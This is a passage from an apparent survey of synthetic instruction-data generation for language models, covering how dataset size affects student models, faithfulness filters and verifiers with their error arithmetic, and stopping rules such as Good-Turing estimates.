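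Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the average did, some rising and others falling. As the dataset grew from 27,000 to 52,000 examples, the student gained 4.1 points on InfoTabs and 2.7 on TabFact, which both test fact-checking. It lost 2.2 points on TABMWP, which tests arithmetic with tables, and 1.9 on QTSumm, which tests summaries. A developer who cared mainly about arithmetic would have been better off with the smaller dataset.

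The plateau may also depend on the generator. When GPT-4o wrote the data, the student's score rose from 51.9% after about 3,000 examples to 60.7% after 27,000. Zheng and colleagues switched to the Llama generator for the larger test because GPT-4o was expensive, so they have no GPT-4o result at 52,000 examples. Guo and colleagues' student models also stopped improving earlier when a weaker model wrote their data.

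Selecting examples mattered more than adding them. When the team skipped the step that picks out tasks the student does badly, they had 34,000 GPT-4o examples instead of 27,000, but the student scored 56.3% instead of 60.7%. Three other students also had lower averages with the larger set, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. However, two of these three did better with it on a benchmark of unusual table tasks, one by five points, so the additional examples were evidently useful for some things.

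### Scores that rise and then fall

*ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) generates data for training a model to use software tools. For each example, the generator receives random batches of 50 tools over ten steps. At each step, it tries up to three tools and adds the most useful successful call to a workflow. It also writes a user request that the finished workflow would satisfy. Because the calls come before the request, the pipeline avoids requests that no available tool can handle.

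Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 100, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples. Accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, rose and then fell as the dataset grew, but every trained version still beat the original model. Their main 4B model, trained on 500 examples, beat the original by 8.0 points.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, found a much later peak with medical data. A small model reads each source document and describes what a good question and answer about it would look like. Qwen3-235B then writes one pair to match that description. Training on the main dataset of about 26,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five medical benchmarks from 44.1% to 52.3%. The averages exclude a sixth benchmark, MedQA, because the team used its test questions to guide generation.

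The 8B model improved clearly with the first 5,000 to 10,000 pairs and peaked around 25,000 to 30,000 on most benchmarks. At 40,000, its scores either rose very little or fell slightly. The 14B model from the same family did best overall at 40,000, although it peaked earlier on HealthBench, a test of health advice. The best dataset size therefore depends on the student model as well as the data.

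The 8B model peaked at a dataset size close to the number of source documents, 26,435. With one pair per document, a set of 40,000 would require new documents or second questions about documents already used. The match may be a coincidence, and the 14B model still benefited from the larger set.

### Scores below the untrained model

In *STORM-BORN*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used several language models to turn mathematical derivations from research papers into questions and answers. Mathematicians then chose the 100 best and most difficult. To test whether this selection helped, the team trained LLaMA2-7B, an old and weak model, on progressively larger and less selective sets. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

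| Training data | GSM8K, no worked examples | GSM8K, eight worked examples | MATH, no worked examples | MATH, four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96% | 14.33% | 1.60% | 4.44% |
| Best 100 | 8.80% | 16.98% | 2.60% | 4.56% |
| Best 500 | 8.11% | 15.09% | 2.40% | 4.52% |
| 2,000 from the pipeline | 6.70% | 14.87% | 2.28% | 4.46% |
| Full unfiltered set | 5.16% | 14.10% | 2.58% | 4.92% |

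Training on the full set was worse than no training only on GSM8K. Without worked examples in the prompt, it reduced GSM8K accuracy from 7.96% to 5.16%, or about 37 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. With worked examples, the student did almost as well as the untrained model. On MATH, training on the full set beat no training both with and without worked examples, and gave the best result of all with them.

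The experiment also can't separate the effects of size and quality, because each larger set was less selective. Training on 100 random examples from the full set would be a useful comparison. If that did as much damage as training on the whole set, the problem would be quality rather than quantity.

### What could make a curve turn down

A little calculus helps to explain how an additional example can do harm. Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in which a change of parameters would increase it fastest. Let **g** be the gradient for a new training example and **h** the gradient for a test question. One small training step on the new example, with step size η, changes the loss on the test question by approximately

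−η **g** · **h**

The step lowers the test loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that **g** · **h** is positive. If they point in opposite directions, the loss rises and the test answer becomes less likely. When the student has already learned an example thoroughly, **g** is close to zero, so repeating the example should have little effect.

Fan and colleagues use a version of this formula to score generated pairs. They drew random subsets of 2,000 pairs from their data, trained a student on each, and compared the subsets' scores with the students' accuracy. A fitted curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy, and 54% with subsets of 4,000. Datasets of the same size from the same generator can therefore differ considerably in how well they train a student.

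**Repetition** alone should flatten a curve, since repeats add little. It could also lower the score if the student starts to memorize particular wordings or favours topics that appear too often. Zhou and colleagues suspect repetition in ToolGrad because the generator has no memory of earlier examples and tends to reuse similar tools. However, they measured tool variety by changing the number of steps per example in sets of 500, so their results don't show how repetition increased between 100 and 2,000 examples.

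**Errors** could turn a curve down even if they never become more common. Suppose that a correct pair raises the student's score by *a* on average, a wrong pair lowers it by *b*, and a share *e* of the pairs are wrong. The expected effect of the next pair is

(1 − *e*)*a* − *eb*

Suppose a correct pair improves the student by *a* on average, a wrong pair harms it by *b*, and a fraction *e* of new pairs are wrong. Adding pairs then makes the student worse when *e* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Early in a run, the student learns a lot from each correct pair. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, new pairs help on average as long as fewer than a third are wrong. Later, most correct pairs repeat things the student already knows, so *a* shrinks. If it falls to 0.1 while *b* stays at 2, the break-even error rate is 4.8%. A generator with a constant 5% error rate would therefore improve the student at first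 and eventually make it worse.

This model assumes that wrong pairs stay equally harmful as the dataset grows, which is plausible if each contains a new error but less plausible if the generator keeps repeating the same one. It also assumes that each pair's effect is independent of the others. None of the studies above tested the model.

In TableDreamer, the error rate may have risen. Each round makes the tasks harder, so Zheng and colleagues suspect that some became too difficult for the generator to answer correctly. The judge may also have become less reliable at identifying the student's weaknesses. They offer this as a reason to expect a plateau, but they did not measure the accuracy of the later answers.

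Incorrect tool calls are a less likely cause in ToolGrad, because the pipeline runs each call and leaves out those that fail. But a call can run successfully and still be the wrong response to the request, and the generator also writes the requests.

**Narrowing** happens when the data mostly contains one kind of task or one style of answer. Most ToolGrad examples require several calls to several tools. On the leaderboard's synthetic questions, training raised the 4B model's accuracy on such tasks from 36.0% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on tasks that require choosing one tool from several fell from 88.0% to 86.5%. That small drop could be chance, but a larger dataset with the same mixture would push the model further towards the same kind of response.

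A student model can lose some skill after training on very little data. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on their best 100 examples, its GSM8K score rose from 15.4% to 42.9% without worked examples in the prompt, but fell from 50.3% to 45.5% with eight. The training seems to have taught the model to answer directly while making it worse at learning from the prompt. A curve based on only one kind of prompt would show either the gain or the loss, but not both.

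**Over-training** is possible because a larger dataset usually means more training steps. TableDreamer used two passes over the data in batches of 128, so 27,000 examples gave about 420 updates and 52,000 gave about 810. ToolGrad used three passes at every size, so the largest set involved about 20 times as much training as the smallest. More updates move the student further from the original model and can weaken abilities the new data doesn't exercise.

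The results in OptimSyn are hard to explain by bad data alone. The 8B and 14B students came from the same model family, but only the 8B model generally stopped improving before 40,000 pairs. If the later pairs were simply wrong, they should have hurt both models. The 14B model may have had more capacity to learn from the later pairs, or the training settings may have suited it better.

None of these five studies measured faithfulness at each point on its curve, so they can't show whether errors caused a fall in the score. Measuring faithfulness would still not be enough if the larger sets also involved more training steps. A useful comparison would need three students trained for the same number of steps, one on early pairs, one on late pairs, and one on the late pairs with their errors corrected. If correcting the errors restored the score, they would be the main cause of the fall, but if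 it made no difference, repetition or narrowing would be more likely.

### Why a small share of false statements matters

A student model's average score on a general benchmark could rise even as the model learns many specific falsehoods, because the benchmark will probably test few of the wrong answers in a large dataset.

Atmakuru and Goyal (November 2026) found evidence that models pick up particular false statements from training. Recall of the false statements the training rewarded rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements the model had never trained on. This difference shows that the model didn't simply become more willing to repeat falsehoods in general.

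Their experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In instruction tuning, the student doesn't write the answers itself, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The 4.83 points therefore don't estimate how much an ordinary generated dataset would mislead a student.

Some researchers deliberately teach a model a false statement by training it on generated documents, often tens of thousands, that treat the statement as true. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves a bias in the model's internal activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. Training on fewer documents leaves a weaker bias. Mixing in ordinary text also weakens it, which suggests that the bias comes partly from training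 on so much material about one subject.

### Training on billions or trillions of tokens

The datasets above contain at most tens of thousands of examples. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger range in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. Their pipeline, SynthLLM, extracts concepts from web documents and combines those from different documents into new questions, which allows many more possible questions than using one document at a time.

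They found that the student's loss follows a *rectified scaling law*:

*L*(*D*) = *B* / (*D*₀ + *D*^β) + *E*

Here *D* is the amount of generated data, and *D*₀ represents the useful knowledge the student gained in earlier training. *B* and β control how quickly the loss falls, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If *D*₀ is large, the first examples make little difference because earlier training already covered much of their content.

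Improvements slowed greatly at around 300 billion tokens, which would be a billion pairs at 300 tokens per pair. An 8B model was estimated to need about one trillion tokens to approach the best performance, and a 3B model about four trillion. These estimates come from extending fitted curves, so they are much less certain than the results within the tested range. The formula also could not predict a downturn like the ones in ToolGrad and OptimSyn, because for any positive constants its predicted loss always falls as *D* grows.

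The two studies also found different effects of model size. In SynthLLM, larger students needed less data to approach their best performance, while in OptimSyn the larger student kept benefiting from more data for longer. The subjects, pipelines and amounts of data were very different, so neither result gives a general rule.

At this scale, the variety of the generated text seems to matter more. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) tested ways of rewriting web pages for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company reports that using a variety of rewriting methods is critical for the benefits to continue over trillions of tokens. Its method, BeyondWeb, turns pages into questions and answers, changes their style and reorganizes their content.

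The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks. In the three comparison mixtures with synthetic data, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and the rest were ordinary web text.

| Training data | 1B model, 1 trillion tokens | 3B model, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model) | 52.2% | 55.8% |
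| Nemotron-Synth (several kinds of rewriting) | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% |

Both datasets with several kinds of rewriting beat the one that used only questions and answers. But they also started from better web pages, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. Some caution about the comparison is also warranted because DatologyAI sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product.

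Cosmopedia, a generated dataset of about 27 billion tokens, was too small to train either model without repetition. The 3B model went through it about 2.7 times and the 1B model about 15 times. Compared with question-and-answer rewriting, Cosmopedia gave slightly better results in the shorter 3B run and slightly worse results in the longer 1B run. Heavy reuse may explain the change, but the models also differed in size and the gaps were at most half a point.

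DatologyAI also tested ways to train a model when web text is limited. Having a model write continuations of existing pages was only a little better than training on the same pages again. Text designed to fill gaps in the web data helped much more. Conversations, for example, make up only 2.7% of web text. Adding more of them improved the results at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

### The value of a little human data

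Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human-written training examples with generated ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% of the human data reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it severely. Adding as few as 125 human examples to a fully synthetic dataset reliably improved performance. Matching the benefit of 200 human examples took at least ten times as many generated ones.

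Those results come from older generators and two kinds of task. TableDreamer, a later paper, reports more mixed results. After training on 27,000 GPT-4o examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.3% on nine table benchmarks. Adding 350 human-written examples, 50 from each of seven benchmarks, raised the average only to 62.9%. The model's score rose by 6.3 points on TABMWP and 8.4 on AIT-QA, a set of questions about airline tables, but fell by 10.4 on InfoTabs.

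Training on about 120,000 human examples alone gave an average of 61.9%, slightly below the average from the 27,000 generated examples. The student did well on most of the benchmarks that the human data came from, but its score on AIT-QA, which was not among them, fell from 43.6% before training to 27.2%. Most of the human answers were a word or two long, and Zheng and colleagues think the student learned habits specific to the source benchmarks. Combining the two datasets gave the best average, 67.6%, although the AIT-QA score recovered only to 32.9%.

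## How are unfaithful examples filtered out, and what do the filters miss?

Most pipelines start with the checks that need the least compute. A script checks the format of each pair and sometimes its exact wording, then a model judges whether the source supports the pairs that pass. Every check lets some bad pairs through and rejects some good ones.

### Format checks

In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions from 906 Panasonic technical documents and filtered them with simple rules. The answer options had to contain text, not just letters, and the answer had to be a list of option letters. They ran the same pipeline with two generators.

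| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 23,910 | 26,395 |
| Removed by the filters | 43% | 0.5% |
| Cost of generation | $3.2 | $330 |
| Cost per accepted pair | 0.02 cents | 1.3 cents |

The stronger generator followed the format far more reliably, but Qwen's accepted pairs still cost about a fiftieth as much as Claude's.

These rejection rates don't measure faithfulness, because none of the rules compares an answer with its document. For about a fifth of the dataset, the prompt specified questions that the supplied documents could not help answer, so that students would learn to cope with irrelevant documents. Those pairs passed the filters about as often as the others.

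### Quotations, duplicate questions and a grader

Badrinath Krishna (2024) built the *AttackQA* dataset from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. The generator, Llama 3 8B, had to quote word for word the text that supported each answer. A program can detect invented quotations with very little computation by searching for them in the document. But a genuine quotation may not support the answer. For example, the generator could write that children need an adult at the Marlow Street baths because the pool is two metres deep, and quote "Children under eight must swim with an adult", which doesn't give a reason for the rule.

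The pipeline also removed every question that appeared more than once, on the grounds that a question that fits two documents isn't specific to either. This catches only exact duplicates, unlike the word-overlap test in Self-Instruct.

A separate model then graded each pair against its document. To test possible graders, Badrinath Krishna scored 400 pairs by hand and set aside 80 for testing. 26 of those 80 were bad, but GPT-4o flagged only two pairs as bad and Llama 3 70B flagged none. After fine-tuning on the other 320 pairs, Llama 3 70B identified good pairs with 84.2% precision and 89% recall, which means it accepted 48 of the 54 good pairs and 9 of the 26 bad ones. This filtering reduced the share of bad pairs from 32.5% to about 16%. The same 80 pairs were also used to decide when to stop training the grader, so its true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

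AttackQA's models are now old, but newer pipelines use similar checks. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, a program checks that each labelled phrase appears in the text. GPT-4o-mini repairs the records that fail, and later stages remove near-copies and audit the result before release. *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps pairs that a small ready-made judge model scores at least 4 out of 5. The rubric mainly covers whether the answer addresses the request, although in practice the judge also removes some answers that the source doesn't support.

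### Separate checks for support and quality

*Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) used separate models to check faithfulness and general quality. After a format check, an entailment model tested whether the passage supported the generated example. The filter then removed examples that scored below 0.5 on a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to predict how much people will like an answer. Human annotators assessed 100 questions from the unfiltered data and 100 from the filtered data.

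| Annotators' judgment | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Question is relevant to the passage | 67% | 92% |
| Question is clear | 63% | 67% |
| Answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% |
| Answer is faithful to the passage | 53% | 76% |

The filters helped a lot, but about a quarter of the accepted answers were still unfaithful. Clarity hardly improved, probably because neither model tested for it directly.

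*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern version of this design. Its pipeline stores the exact passage behind each pair, and a judge model checks the answer's claims against it. Another check scores general quality without the passage. The general quality score was a poor substitute for checking the source. On a benchmark of human-labelled dialogues, the largest judge had an F1 score of 0.61 with the exact passage, 0.59 with a passage found by a search system, and only 0.18 when it scored quality alone.

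Bhattacharjee and colleagues are partly right to conclude that both checks are necessary because they reject largely different items. With the largest judge and an 8B generator, the source check rejected 26.3% of items and the quality check rejected 54.4%, including about two-thirds of those that failed the source check. The 8.5% of items that failed only the source check are still worth removing, but much of the apparent difference between the checks comes from how strict the quality check was.

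The team also planted faults in about a fifth of the items. In the 8B generator's data, the largest judge's checks caught 90% of the answers that contradicted the source but only 28% of the faulty instructions. In a 1.7B generator's data, the same checks caught 30% of the contradictions. A filter's accuracy on one generator's output may therefore not apply to another's.

### Sending rejected items back

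Some pipelines try to repair rejected items. Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, used Llama 3.3 70B to write training examples aimed at a small model's weaknesses. To avoid self-preference, they chose a judge from a different model family, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored each batch from 1 to 10 on whether it followed the plan, would be useful for training and resembled the original examples. If the average was below 7, the batch went back to the generator with feedback, up to three times.

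Scoring whole batches saves money but can hide faults in individual items. If the batch score reflects the average quality of its items, nine items worth 8 and one worth 1 would average 7.3, and the bad item would pass. The relevance score is meant to prevent invented content, but it compares the format and style with an earlier example, so it doesn't directly test faithfulness.

Without this quality control, the student's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 37.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 52.6% to 52.3% on a set of science questions. Each test had only about 500 questions, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

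Repeated attempts also give an unfaithful answer more chances to pass. Suppose a question has no answer in the source, so every answer is unfaithful. A check that catches 80% of bad answers would accept the first attempt 20% of the time. If its verdicts are independent across attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. *CasualSynth* (2026) proposes a useful measure for retry loops: the share of finally accepted items that contain a factual error the entailment model missed.

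Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a more targeted repair process. When an item failed the source check, the pipeline tried different sampling temperatures, a stricter prompt and a new question. With the 8B generator, 1,993 of 8,039 items failed the source check at first. Of these, 1,839 passed it on a later attempt, but about half of those then failed the quality check. Across three generators, the whole repair process increased the number of accepted items by 42%.

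The same judge that rejected the original items also approved the repairs, so a higher yield doesn't prove that the repaired items were good. A student trained on the 8B generator's data scored 0.573 on ROUGE-L with no filtering, 0.576 with ordinary filtering, and 0.559 when the data included repaired items. Ordinary filtering helped more with the 1.7B generator's data, raising the score from 0.523 to 0.539. These differences are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that much of the variation between filtering methods may be noise.

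### Why constant accuracy does not mean constant quality

Even if a filter's accuracy never changes, the quality of what it accepts depends on what goes in. Let *e* be the share of generated items that are bad, φ the share of good items that the filter keeps, and ψ the share of bad items that it keeps. The share of accepted items that are bad is

*e*ψ / [*e*ψ + (1 − *e*)φ]

The table shows the result for a filter that passes 95% of good items (φ = 0.95) and 20% of bad ones (ψ = 0.2).

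| Bad items before filtering | Items rejected | Bad items among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 57.5% | 32.9% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of bad items to good ones by a fixed factor, ψ/φ, which is about 0.21 here, so if the generator gets worse during a run, the accepted data gets worse too. The accepted data can also get worse when removing repeats leaves a higher share of errors for a later check.

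A rising rejection rate can be an early warning of this. If φ and ψ are known, the share of bad items before filtering can be estimated from the rejection rate *R*:

*e* = (*R* − 1 + φ) / (φ − ψ)

A rejection rate alone reveals very little about a filter, because one that rejected 40% of items at random would do nothing for quality. In *ScIRGen* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific research, human experts approved 86% of the unfiltered answers. A GPT-4 filter raised the approval rate only to 89% while keeping 49% of the good answers. These figures imply that it rejected about 53% of all answers, including roughly 63% of the bad ones and 51% of the good ones. A filter designed to test faithfulness raised the approval rate to 95%.

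The estimate can also be far off if the test sample isn't typical. AttackQA's grader removed about 12% of the full dataset, from 28,686 pairs to 25,335. In the test with 80 pairs, it wrongly rejected 11% of the good ones, so the formula implies that only about 1% of the full dataset was bad. But nearly a third of the hand-scored pairs were bad. Those pairs may have been worse than the dataset as a whole, and 80 pairs give only rough estimates of φ and ψ.

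### What passes every check

Entailment checks test whether the source supports each claim in an answer, so they can easily miss omissions. Suppose the question is who can swim at the Marlow Street baths, and the answer is "Children under eight can." The passage supports this, but the answer leaves out the condition that they need an adult. A judge can look for missing information if its rubric includes completeness, but it has to compare the answer with everything relevant in the source.

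Filters also can't fix **uneven coverage**, because they only remove items, and they may make it worse. Suppose half of the questions are about prose and half are about tables, and the generator answers 95% of the prose questions correctly but only 40% of the table questions. The filter in the table above would accept 91% of the prose questions and 50% of the table questions. Table questions would then make up 35% of the dataset instead of half, and 24% of them would have wrong answers.

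*FaithLens* (2025), a method for training a model to detect unfaithful text, adds a separate filter for diversity because filtering for correct labels can leave too many easy examples.

**Errors shared by the generator and the judge** are particularly hard to find, and asking the judge again won't help. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) uses one model family to generate and check its data, and treats the resulting score as a signal for selecting training examples, not as a measure of true faithfulness. A judge from another family should help, but it isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o, which comes from a different family than AttackQA's generator, still missed nearly all the bad pairs.

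Yehudai and colleagues' annotators found that some unfaithful answers added correct information that the source didn't contain. A strict faithfulness filter should reject these answers, but whether that is desirable depends on what the dataset is for. A model that answers questions about a company's policies should probably stick to the documents, while a general assistant may benefit from the extra facts.

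*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training data filtered against external documents with data filtered using the model's internal estimates of which claims were true. The second dataset contained fewer claims that the documents supported, but the model trained on it made more factual statements, as judged by the same documents.

### How good must a verifier be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a result about this for a simple task with two possible labels. A generator labels the examples, a *verifier* decides which to keep, and a student trains on those. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

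1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if it is above. This threshold is the point at which half of the accepted labels are wrong, as setting *e*ψ equal to (1 − *e*)φ shows. Without a verifier, ψ = φ and the threshold is 50%. With the filter in the earlier table, it rises to about 83%.

The theorem is much too optimistic for instruction data. With two labels and unlimited examples, correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. But if a dataset contains one false claim about the depth of a pool, a thousand correct pairs about other subjects won't correct it. The theorem still shows that a verifier doesn't have to be perfect, because its value depends on how much more often it keeps good items than bad ones.

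Feng and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained a student model to calculate eigenvalues using answers from an earlier model, the generator. A student trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though the generator had trained on only 200,000 examples. With a perfect verifier, the student's accuracy nearly doubled. The student began to beat the generator when the threshold reached about 0.65, which in this experiment corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and a little over half of the wrong ones.

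In a simulation of the two-label task, a student trained on about 10,000 examples filtered by the weakest verifier did better than one trained on more of them. Filtering therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger dataset will be better, though the 10,000 figure means little for instruction data because the task is simple and artificial.

A stronger model also isn't always a better verifier. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, selecting the ones most predictable to Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Llama-2's own selection worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. Selecting by predictability is crude, so a modern judge with a rubric might do much better.

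Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers with a consistent bias in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their linear model, more accepted data reduces random error but leaves the error from the bias unchanged. If the student generates the next dataset and the process repeats, the student moves towards the verifier's biased estimate. A slightly biased verifier can therefore improve the student at first and later limit its progress or make it worse. In a test with handwritten digits, students with weaker verifiers stopped improving early or deteriorated.

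Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a linear model trained on its own answers. The verifier has the right answer and accepts any response within a distance δ of it. The error in each response combines the model's existing error on that question with some added randomness. When there is little randomness, a small δ mostly selects questions the model already answers well, so the model has little to learn from them. Reducing δ also leaves fewer examples.

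When Sheen and Zhou let training change only some of the model's parameters, the error first fell and then rose as the verifier became stricter. The model trained on its own output, so the result may not apply when a stronger generator teaches a weaker student. But it gives a precise reason why the most accurate accepted data isn't always the most useful.

### The cost of strict filtering

In *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) used the Self-Instruct method to collect 10,000 instructions and found that 58% of the instructions generated were rejected. At that rate, about 2.4 instructions must be generated for each one accepted. The share rejected grew as the pool got larger. Most were rejected because their wording was too similar to that of other instructions, so the 58% doesn't measure how many were wrong or unfaithful.

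Their alternative raised the limit on word overlap from 0.7 to 0.85, which reduced the share of instructions rejected to about 20%. To limit the effect of the extra repetition, they put dissimilar instructions together in each training batch. They also replaced seed examples that led to too many repeats. The alternative needed 36% fewer calls to the generator for the same number of accepted instructions.

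A Llama-3-8B student trained on the new data averaged 46.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for ordinary Self-Instruct. The paper reports this as a 5.2% improvement, but that figure is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from a rise in one win rate from 4.6% to 5.4%. Because several parts of the method changed at once, the experiment can't show that a looser filter improves the student. It does suggest that developers can keep many of the rejected instructions without much harm.

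Strict filtering can still help when the unfiltered data is poor. Kim and colleagues cite AlpaGasus, in which a language model selected about 9,000 examples from a set of 52,000. Training on the smaller set worked at least as well as training on all 52,000.

Filters that check correctness also discard good items. *PADMÉ* (2026) generates pairs of outputs, labels the better one in each pair, and uses judge models to remove pairs with doubtful labels. Filtering raised the share of labels that matched the majority of human annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. But of the 36 pairs in the human study that the first judge rejected, 14 had correct labels.

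## When should generation stop?

A stopping rule combines a signal, such as the share of repeats in the latest batch, with a threshold that ends the run. Developers should set both before they start, because every signal is noisy and someone who picks the threshold afterwards can justify stopping almost anywhere. The table compares six kinds of rule. Researchers have tested most of them only on other kinds of data, so the thresholds may not suit instruction pairs.

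| Rule | When generation ends | Main cost | Tested on instruction data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | The dataset reaches a set size | Almost none | Yes |
| Novelty threshold | Too few of the examples are distinct | Comparing examples | No, designed for time series |
| Marginal gain | No remaining candidate promises enough improvement | Scoring a pool of candidates | No, small classification tasks |
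| Student saturation | More data stops raising the student's score | Training several students | No, small classifiers |
| Fitted curve | The predicted gain from doubling the data is too small | Training several students | The forecasts, but not the rule |
| Generate and select | A budget runs out, and an algorithm keeps a subset | Generating examples that go unused | No, text classifiers |

### Fixed counts

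Many pipelines, including Self-Instruct and Meta's tool, stop at a number of examples chosen in advance. This makes the cost predictable, but the number often comes from experience with another dataset and can be very wrong. In published results, performance peaked below 2,000 examples in ToolGrad and levelled off after about 27,000 in TableDreamer.

A stopping point found in one study sometimes holds in another. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to identify themes in interviews with parents of children who had a heart condition. They aimed for 200 to 300 examples because an earlier study had found that gains levelled off there. When they tested different dataset sizes themselves, performance peaked at about 300 examples.

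Those 300 examples had limited variety because a model produced the answers by paraphrasing ten human-written themes thirty times each. Three hundred unrelated pairs would contain far more information and might need a very different stopping point. Counting examples also doesn't show whether they have become repetitive or unfaithful.

### How much is still new?

A novelty rule stops the run when too many examples resemble earlier ones. *Forging Time Series with Language* (Rousseau, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for generating time series, such as records of electricity demand. A language model writes each series as a short list of numbers. For each series, the pipeline sums the squares of the numbers and rounds the total to four decimal places. It then divides the count of distinct totals by the count of valid series so far. Generation stops when this ratio falls below a threshold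 or the number of series passes a cap.

The score takes almost no computing power to calculate. However, Rousseau and colleagues generated a fixed number of series when they compared their method with others, so that comparison didn't test the stopping rule.

A developer could use the same score for instruction data by counting distinct questions. However, it describes the whole dataset rather than the newest examples. Suppose the first 10,000 questions are all distinct and every later one is a repeat. With a threshold of 0.8, the run would continue to 12,500 questions, and the last 2,500 would add nothing. Scoring only the latest batch, by comparing it with everything before it, would avoid this delay.

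### Estimating what the next example will add

Statisticians have a more precise tool for this, the *Good-Turing estimate*. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the cryptographic work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War. It uses the things that have appeared exactly once to estimate how often new things will appear. For a dataset generated from documents:

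new facts in the next example ≈ facts covered exactly once / number of examples

The reasoning follows from the coverage model, in which each example has a probability *q* of using a given fact. The fact is new in example *r* + 1 if the first *r* examples all miss it and the next one uses it. The probability of this is

*q*(1 − *q*)^*r*

The probability that exactly one of the *r* + 1 examples uses the fact is

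(*r* + 1)*q*(1 − *q*)^*r*

because any of the *r* + 1 examples could be the one. Dividing the second expression by *r* + 1 gives the first. The same is true of the totals over all facts, whatever their individual probabilities, so nobody needs to know *q*. *Forking* (2026) gives the same identity for the possible continuations of a piece of text. In practice, the difference between *r* and *r* + 1 is too small to matter.

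In the earlier example with ten salient and 90 obscure facts, about 33 facts have appeared exactly once after 100 examples. The estimate is therefore 33/100, or 0.33 new facts in the next example, which matches the true value. (By coincidence, about 33 facts are also still missing.) After 500 examples, about three facts have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 0.006.

The count varies by chance. If facts appear independently, about 95% of runs would have between 24 and 42 such facts after 100 examples, giving estimates from 0.24 to 0.42. This range is narrow enough to distinguish a productive source from an exhausted one.

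An extended version of the formula, which *UCS* (2026) uses to choose examples for prompts, can forecast a whole batch. Let *f*₁ be the number of facts covered once, *f*₂ the number covered twice, and so on. The number of new facts expected from doubling the dataset is

*f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − *f*₄ + …

In the example, this is 33.3 − 16.6 + 5.5 − 1.3 + 0.3, or about 21 new facts from the next 100 examples. Multiplying 0.33 by 100 would give 33, which is too high because it ignores the slowdown. With real data, the later terms are noisy, so *UCS* cuts off the high counts and can smooth the rest.

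A related formula, the *Chao1 estimate*, estimates the number of facts still missing as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). After 100 examples, it gives about 33, which is correct. After ten examples, it gives about 18, when 82 or 83 are missing. The formula is a lower bound, and it can be far too low early in a run, when most of the repeated facts are salient ones. The forecast for the next example is much more accurate at that stage, at 1.09 new facts against a true value of 1.03.

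### Using the estimate on real collections

Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, used these methods to estimate how complete a catalogue of medieval chant was. From 464,532 records, they estimated that it contained at most 56% of the chants for daily prayer services and 69% of a group of chants for the Mass. From 1993 to 2020, about 5% of newly catalogued chants were not already in the database, and this share showed no sign of declining. They concluded that it was too early to stop cataloguing.

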